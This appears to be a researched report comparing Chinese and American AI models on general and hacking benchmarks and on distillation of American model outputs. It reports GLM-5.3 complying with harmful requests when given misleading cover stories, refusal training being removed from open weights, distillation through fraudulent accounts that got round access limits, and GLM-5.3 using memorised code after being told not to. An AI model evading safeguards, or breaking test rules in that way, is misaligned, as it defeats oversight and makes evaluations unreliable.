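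Kimi K3 soon fell in the rankings as new models came out. In August it had 60 points on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as Z.ai's new GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GPT-5.6 Sol had 61 and Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 had 63, though Opus 5 cost $2.34 per task and Kimi K3 cost $0.84. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, restored its position only briefly. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models above it. By then Artificial Analysis had also changed its index in ways that lowered Chinese models' scores.

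CAISI does not appear to have published an overall evaluation of Kimi K3 or any later Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with the British government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. The most recent official American figure for a Chinese model's general ability is therefore the one for GLM-5.2, from the summer.

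### Whether the lag is shrinking

The table lists each model's lag at its release. In the Epoch rows, the two ends of the range are the lags measured against the American models ranked just above and just below the Chinese one.

| Chinese model | Release | American models at about the same level | Lag in months | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-mini (September 2024), o1 (December 2024) | 1 to 4 | Epoch AI |
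| Qwen3 (reasoning version) | 25 July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), o3 (April 2025) | 3 to 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | o1-mini (September 2024), o1 (December 2024) | 8 to 11 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), o3 (April 2025) | 7 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 (early 2026) | 2 | DeepSeek |
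| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026), GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4 to 5 | Epoch AI |

Whether the lag has shrunk depends on the starting date. It has clearly shrunk since 2023, when it reached 14 months, but not since January 2025, when R1 was at least as close to the frontier as Kimi K3 was 18 months later. Measured from the winter of 2025–26, the lag fell from about eight months to five by July. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's cautious count and six on its stricter one.

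The choice of measure can make as much difference as the start date. A commenter argued in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, was less than two months behind American models. Artificial Analysis had given it 54 points, one more than Opus 4.6 from February. In the same month CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. The commenter left out Mythos, and someone replied that the true gap was about six months because Anthropic already had that model in-house in February.

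Cloutier and colleagues object to using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because every benchmark reflects the period it was made in. A test from 2024 may no longer separate the best models of 2026, and a new one may be too hard to rank those of 2024. This is a reason to distrust the percentage gaps that shrank from 15 to 3 during 2026. Epoch's index is less affected by this problem because it links old and new tests through models that took both, though its estimates still depend on having enough of those models.

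Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, makes the most explicit claim that the lag is shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes Mozilla's September analysis, which used data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

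If both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Closed models were 0.8 doublings ahead (4.4 divided by 5.5), and open models were gaining about 0.075 doublings a month. Small errors in either doubling time would change that date a lot. Mozilla advocates open models, and its data stop on 1 September, before the American releases of the autumn.

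On Epoch's and CAISI's broad measures, the leading Chinese models have mostly been three to eight months behind American ones since January 2025, with no steady trend. This is striking because, as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* remarks, American companies have a commanding lead in resources but can't seem to pull away. The gap in ability may still have grown since 2024, because the frontier now gains more than twice as many points a year, so each month of lag amounts to more points.

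### The position in early December 2026

Estimates of the gap at the end of the year range from three to nine months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December, counting from the date one of them first reached its score. Ergo, an American open-weight model from Amazon, was 177 days behind, so the best open-weight models are still Chinese by this measure.

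80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven months, but bases that figure on Epoch's long-run average rather than a new measurement of the autumn's models. ChinaTalk also suggests adding two months, its author's personal estimate, because American companies hold back finished models for longer.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months if limits tighten on chips and on learning from American models. In support, it cites Epoch for a six-to-seven-month gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. That figure probably comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which measured only hacking ability, not the overall lag.

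The best single estimate of the lag is about six months, though it is based more on the past two years' record than on tests of the newest models. Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, and no broad index in December contradicts this. The lag has probably grown since July, because Anthropic and Google released stronger models in the autumn and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not keep up with them on Artificial Analysis's index. Delayed releases may lengthen it further. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

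## How close Chinese models are in hacking ability

Chinese models trail American ones in hacking by about as many months as they do overall, but until August 2026 no published government test showed a Chinese model fully taking over a well-defended target. Hacking should be measured separately because general ability scores combine it with mathematics and science, which matter less to a spy agency or a criminal gang. Governments have also tested hacking more openly than other skills with direct security uses, partly because it is easy to check whether an attack worked.

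AI models have quickly become better at hacking. UK AISI has tracked this ability since 2023, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of its tests. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025, when a model first completed an expert-level task.

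### ExploitBench and The Last Ones

An exploit is a program or input that turns a software flaw into an attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether models can write exploits for 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw. The model receives the vulnerable software and the patch that repairs it, so the benchmark measures skill at attacking known flaws, not at finding new ones.

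The grading software checks for 16 achievements in five levels. The lowest level is reaching the faulty code, and the highest includes arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. CAISI reports the share of all available achievements that a model earns, so a model can score 30 per cent without taking over the target. In May 2026 Lee and Brumley found that GPT-5.5 was the only one of eight public models to reach arbitrary code execution, and it did so on one flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, reached it on 18 flaws.

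The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to steal data from a protected internal database. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The test is easier than a real attack in some ways, because its designers built in a route to the data, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

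### Kimi K3 in July 2026

UK AISI and CAISI ran both tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its release. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20.

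On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two strongest American models had completed it six and seven times out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but on a defended network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

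These results are preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score on CAISI's scale comes from ExploitBench alone. The institutes switched off the American developers' system-level safeguards, which block many hacking requests in the public versions. Testing without them is the right way to compare what the two countries' developers can build, but it overstates how much hacking help an ordinary customer of an American company can get.

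Tests by Irregular, a private security company, also showed Kimi K3 improving on GLM-5.2 without matching the best models. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records no verified successes for Kimi K3 on a harder set of tasks involving open-ended research on real software.

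### UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind frontier closed models in hacking. The institute's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The shorter end of the new range comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or attacking a website. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. CAISI independently placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6 in hacking.

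Chinese models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was longer than the published range. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

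Other testers found a smaller gap. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, judged GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Neither task requires writing a finished exploit, the skill in which Chinese models were weakest. But *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2's predecessor, beat Opus 4.6 at both finding and exploiting flaws in ten private scenarios, one based on a flaw at a major American bank. Ten scenarios are too few to overturn the institutes' results, though they suggest that the lag in some kinds of hacking was under four months.

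### How a short lag can go with a large gap

A lag of four months is compatible with a score of 0 out of 41 against 20, because American models improved unusually fast in the months after they passed the Chinese level. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), calls Mythos Preview a step change in writing exploits. GLM-5.2 came out in June, four months behind when compared with Opus 4.6. But in CAISI's tests it scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

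Tasks with many stages also magnify differences in skill. Suppose an exploit has five stages and fails if any one of them fails. A model that completes each stage half the time will finish about 3 per cent of its exploits (0.5⁵), while a model that completes each stage 87 per cent of the time will finish about 50 per cent. An evaluator who counts only finished exploits would miss that the weaker model can do every stage.

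For the same reason, a rival that improves moderately at each stage can go from almost no finished exploits to many in one release. UK AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in ability that American models made in the spring.

### GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1

Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, came close to matching that jump on ExploitBench about four months after it happened. Anthropic later made 410 attempts each with GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview produced 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, also put GLM-5.3 close to the score that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos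 5.

| Model | Country | Release or announcement (2026) | ExploitBench score (per cent) | Who measured or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | April | 41 | CAISI |
| Mythos Preview | US | April | 57 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | China | June | 21 to 24 | CAISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | US | June | 78 | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | China | July | 32 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | China | August | 54 | Z.ai |

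The testers used different set-ups, so small differences in the table mean little. The rate of complete exploits varies even more. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14 per cent of Anthropic's attempts, but Lee and Brumley found that it could take control of 18 of the 41 targets, or 44 per cent. Z.ai and Anthropic also had reasons to present GLM-5.3 as strong, since Z.ai sells it and Anthropic argues that such models are dangerous to publish.

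GLM-5.3 may also have benefited from earlier exposure to the benchmark. Lee and Brumley published its code and the public models' full transcripts in May, three months before Z.ai announced the model. But GLM-5.3 also improved on tests it could not have been trained on in this way. On 100 tasks from Anthropic's internal benchmark, it took control of the target program 4 per cent of the time, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. In a session with Anthropic's researchers, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack.

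NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems in hacking, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. Barry estimates a longer gap of six to seven months for open-weight models.

GLM-5.3 again looked weaker on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. It completed 3 of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12, though the tests were not identical. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 eight months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. That gap is only a rough guide to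 the lag, but it fits UK AISI's finding that Chinese models are further behind on long attacks than on single tasks.

Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. When Irregular forbade this in a separate test, the model repeatedly did it anyway. Closed models had also relied on remembered code, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between countries.

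In November the testing company Vals found a much smaller gap on two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek open-weight model completed an average of 73 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for Daybreak, an OpenAI hacking model for trusted partners. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* does not name the DeepSeek version, which was probably V4.1. The two models did equally well on some tasks, but an average over easy and hard tasks can hide a large difference on the hard ones. Vals also found that an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

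### What changes when the weights are public

The main safeguard left on a downloaded model is its training to refuse harmful requests. UK AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

Chinese models refused requests inconsistently even before anyone tampered with them. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI sent it, but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of work without stating a harmful purpose. It was harder to hijack with hidden instructions than other open-weight models, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

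Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. But when Irregular tested the officially released weights, the model refused none of its attack scenarios. According to Realtid, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 complied with harmful requests in 64 per cent of cases when given a misleading cover story. Anthropic's researchers also made an altered copy that refused less and kept most of its normal abilities.

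A hostile user without special access may therefore get more help from a Chinese model that is months behind than from a better American one that blocks the request. The gap measured with American safeguards switched off matters little to that user. Public weights also help defenders, who can examine their own systems cheaply without sending confidential data to another company. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models in July to fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents.

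Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, to make the model less useful to attackers, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, and a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. If they are right, Moonshot had a better hacking model than the one it offered to the public, and tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro will understate what the company can build. Even the filtered model outperformed its predecessor. Filtering the training data should be harder to undo than a refusal, because anyone who downloads the weights would have to teach the model the missing skills. The general coding ability that Moonshot kept would make that easier.

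## Distillation, or training on the outputs of American models

Chinese developers train some of their models on text written by American models, a practice called distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how the Chinese companies work called it one factor among several, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. How much Chinese developers rely on distillation affects how close China is, because a developer that depends on it will fall further behind if it loses access to American models, while one that uses it as a shortcut could continue without it.

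### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer first chooses prompts that require the skill it wants the student to learn, such as repairing faulty programs. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's written reasoning if it can get it. Next it filters the results, for example by running each repaired program and keeping those that pass their tests. Finally, it trains the student to predict the text it kept, token by token, as in ordinary training.

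In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small distillation project. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. NDTV published the review in November 2026.

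In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its choice of words. At each point in a passage, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the student gives it a probability q(v). Training reduces the loss

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1. A student that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.55 (using natural logarithms), and a student that matches the teacher has a loss of 0.33.

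Companies that sell access to closed models don't show customers these probabilities, as Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A customer has only the tokens that the teacher happened to produce, y₁ to yₙ, and trains the student to minimise

L = −Σ log q(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the teacher answers "Canberra", the student's loss on that token is 0.51, and the answer doesn't include the 10% probability the teacher gave Sydney. Over many samples, the average loss is the same as before (0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.55). Sampled text therefore trains the student towards the same target, but the developer needs more of it.

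A developer can also use the stronger model as a grader. The student writes several answers to a prompt, the stronger model scores them, and the training software makes the student more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones. The student is never trained on the stronger model's own answers, but it learns to write answers that the stronger model would score highly. scaling01 notes that even this can count as distillation.

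The word "distillation" now covers all of these uses, though they differ in how much of the teacher's ability they transfer. Lambert thinks most distillation is rather benign, because developers mainly use the stronger model to process and tidy data they already have. He calls such synthetic data arguably AI researchers' most useful tool for improving models from day to day. American developers also distill their own models, and academics distill other people's.

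### What a student can learn

Distillation works best for a specific skill that the student model's developer has not yet learned to train. Lambert gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which in February 2026 was unusually good at agentic work, meaning long tasks in which a model uses software tools by itself. A developer without its own training set-up for such work could gain a lot from a modest number of Claude's transcripts. Distilling mathematical skill was less useful by then because so many models were already good at mathematics.

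The results of distillation are hard to predict, and training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse. Distillation also does little to replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own attempts at a task. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating those attempts, and another model can't make them for the student. A transcript of Claude repairing a program without a mistake, for example, gives the student no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

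Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distilled models do not inherit its protections against misuse but do gain general reasoning ability, which extends to subjects the transcripts barely mention. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model became more capable in dangerous areas such as biology even when the transcripts contained little biology. A company that blocks questions about weapons may therefore still pass on some of the ability to answer them.

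A student can surpass its teacher, though this is unusual. Lambert believes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so when Anthropic distilled it from versions of the larger Opus. This is possible partly because developers can filter the teacher's answers. Suppose a teacher has a 40 per cent chance of solving each hard problem. If the developer asks four times and keeps only correct solutions, it will have at least one for about 87 per cent of the problems (1 − 0.6⁴). The student then trains on better work than the teacher usually produces. A developer can also combine several teachers and add reinforcement learning, so a company that distils need not stay behind.

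### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI began raising concerns privately shortly after DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to Just Security's summary of the memo, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs systematically. Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries.

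Anthropic published much larger numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model.

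In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said this let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he also said the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

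On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies believe that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

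In the same week, Anthropic reported new campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Its list includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not name, and omits StepFun. The table gives all the counts from Anthropic's two disclosures.

| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
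| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic traced accounts to companies through internet addresses, account data and information from other firms. Some of the accounts behind the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its product plans. This is more direct evidence than a resemblance between two models' answers, but outsiders can't check it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, treats the counts as unverified allegations. It also lists an earlier count for Alibaba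 of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of the answers for training, but it also avoided using its own computing power to answer those customers. Z.ai used most of its three million exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

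### Replies from the companies and Beijing

The accused companies have said little in public, which neither confirms nor refutes the accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Z.ai also did not immediately respond when Anthropic accused it again in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

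In July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that collecting outputs from American models could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI, according to NDTV. They were open to acting where a company had stolen intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. In September, Beijing also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

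The Chinese position is partly right. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and eight Chinese agencies encouraged it for industrial uses in a January 2026 policy package, without telling anyone to copy American models. The American complaint is about false accounts and broken contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Some Chinese developers seem unsure what is allowed, since they have asked Beijing's industry regulator which uses of foreign models are acceptable.

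### Problems with the advisory's details

The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek cannot all be right. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. DeepSeek had already released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. When R1 came out, GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one of the smaller GPT models on the list were available, but none of the listed Claude, Gemini or Grok models were.

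The agencies may have meant to include later versions, such as R1's May update or V3.1 from August 2025. More of the listed models would have been available in time for those, but Sonnet 4.5 would still have come too late for either version, and for a campaign that ended in mid-2025. More probably, whoever drafted the passage took a list of every model DeepSeek had ever used and attached it to the two famous names.

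The list also omits o1, the model one would most expect to find on it. R1, a reasoning model, came out about four months after the preview version of o1, and Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing reasoning from its models. If the agencies have evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's outputs, they did not include it in the passage on R1. In written testimony to the House in April 2026, Mahmood also described R1 as the product of a distillation attack and pointed to a paper in which DeepSeek said it had used external data, though that data could have come from many places besides an American model.

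The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls this the advisory's sharpest line, since the figure had led investors to believe that a frontier model could be cheap. The objection is fair in principle, because a student model's developer benefits from the teacher's training without paying for it. The student's cost is therefore a poor guide to the cost of building a comparable model from scratch. But how much this matters for R1 depends on how much distilled data DeepSeek used before January 2025, and the advisory's list is least reliable on that point.

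The agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is possible but hard to reconcile with other evidence. As scaling01 points out, Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and customers couldn't use Fable 5 for part of that time. Moonshot must have finished most of K3's training before Fable 5 came out. It could still have used Fable 5's answers in the last weeks of post-training, and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day shows that such campaigns can move quickly.

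Anthropic's report gives the claim little support. All but one of its misuse cases involved models weaker than Fable, and the exception was a distillation case. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic describes was by Z.ai, which gave up. Moonshot's requests, according to Anthropic, went overwhelmingly to Opus. This does not refute the agencies, because Anthropic published only a selection of its cases and Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller. The agencies may also have intelligence they can't publish. Kratsios had made the same accusation against Moonshot in July.

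Smaller oddities suggest that nobody checked the lists closely. Moonshot's includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, and it counts Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. The advisory is therefore weak evidence about which American model contributed to which Chinese one, but Anthropic's records support the general finding that the companies collected American outputs, and Alibaba's own researchers have partly documented the practice.

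### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development. But a company can put great effort into something that gives it only a moderate advantage. To judge how much distillation helps, one has to compare the amount of distilled data with everything else that goes into a model.

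Using the February figures and assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That is a lot for post-training. His own team used 20 billion tokens of examples at the corresponding stage of Olmo 3, and he thought ten times as many would be reasonable. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to make a negligible difference to its next model.

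The September counts are much larger. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, equivalent to only 4 to 10 per cent of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3-Max's training data. Alibaba can't have trained on all of them, because a long coding session sends the same text back and forth many times. Distilled data on this scale could have a strong effect on how a model reasons and uses tools, but it could not replace pre-training, which gives the model most of its knowledge.

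Published experiments confirm that distillation works, but they don't show how much it has contributed to the leading Chinese models. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 the delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used plans from GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate AI agents. Both projects trained small models in narrow skills. Anthropic reports significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, though it does not say how large the gains were. As a competitor and a supporter of chip controls, it also has reasons to emphasize them. In February it argued that distillation makes Chinese progress look like proof that the controls have failed.

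If distillation were the main cause of the catch-up, the lag should have shrunk as the campaigns grew. Anthropic counted millions of exchanges in February and well over a hundred million by the summer, but the lag has moved between roughly three and eight months since January 2025 with no steady trend. This is only weak evidence against the official view, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting the campaigns, and the lag might have grown without them. scaling01 found that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025. More distillation could explain this, but developers training for the public tests in the index, or using approaches that others had already found, could explain it equally well.

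The Decoder makes a cleverer argument for distillation, based on Kimi K3's hacking results. K3 did well on general tests but never took full control of a target on ExploitBench. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so transcripts collected from Claude would contain little of that skill. A model trained on them should be strong in general but weak at exploits, as K3 is.

But an independently built model of K3's general ability would probably get similar results. K3 was about level with American models from February and March, before the jump in exploit-writing that came with Mythos Preview in April. Seven of the eight public models that ExploitBench tested in May never took full control of a target either, and most of those were American. The result would point to copying only if K3 were weaker at exploits than other models of similar general ability, and no published comparison shows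 that it was. The result is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that dangerous skills come with general reasoning.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 provides better evidence on both sides. According to Anthropic, before the release Z.ai's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking challenges, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. GLM-5.3 then wrote almost as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview. Z.ai had clearly sought help from American models with the skill in which its own model improved most.

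Yet Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview, which was never public. Opus 4.6, the grader, failed to take control of any of the programs that GLM-5.3 sometimes took control of. Anthropic did not name the main teacher. If it was GPT-5.5, which the agencies say Z.ai distilled on a large scale, then GLM-5.3 outscored its teacher on ExploitBench, with 54 per cent by Z.ai's own report against 41 per cent. A model that outperforms the models it was distilled from must have gained some of its skill another way.

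Z.ai attributes the improvement to more post-training. GLM-5.3 has the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2, and the company says it used more varied tasks and more computing power for reinforcement learning. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a developer can't distil the training environments, the software that runs them at scale or the methods for combining them. He wrote this in August, before Anthropic described Z.ai's campaign, and he may have underrated how much a stronger model can help build such environments. Anthropic found that Z.ai had used Claude to write tasks, supply solutions and set up tests.

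The rival explanation for China's progress is that its developers are skilled and are following an approach that others have shown to work. Z.ai's GLM models go back to 2021, and Lambert thinks the company probably uses its computing power more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. He also cites reports that American data companies sell training environments to Chinese developers, perhaps including some that American developers also use. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is the largest open-weight model so far, and pre-training a model of that size takes engineering that transcripts of American models' outputs can't supply.

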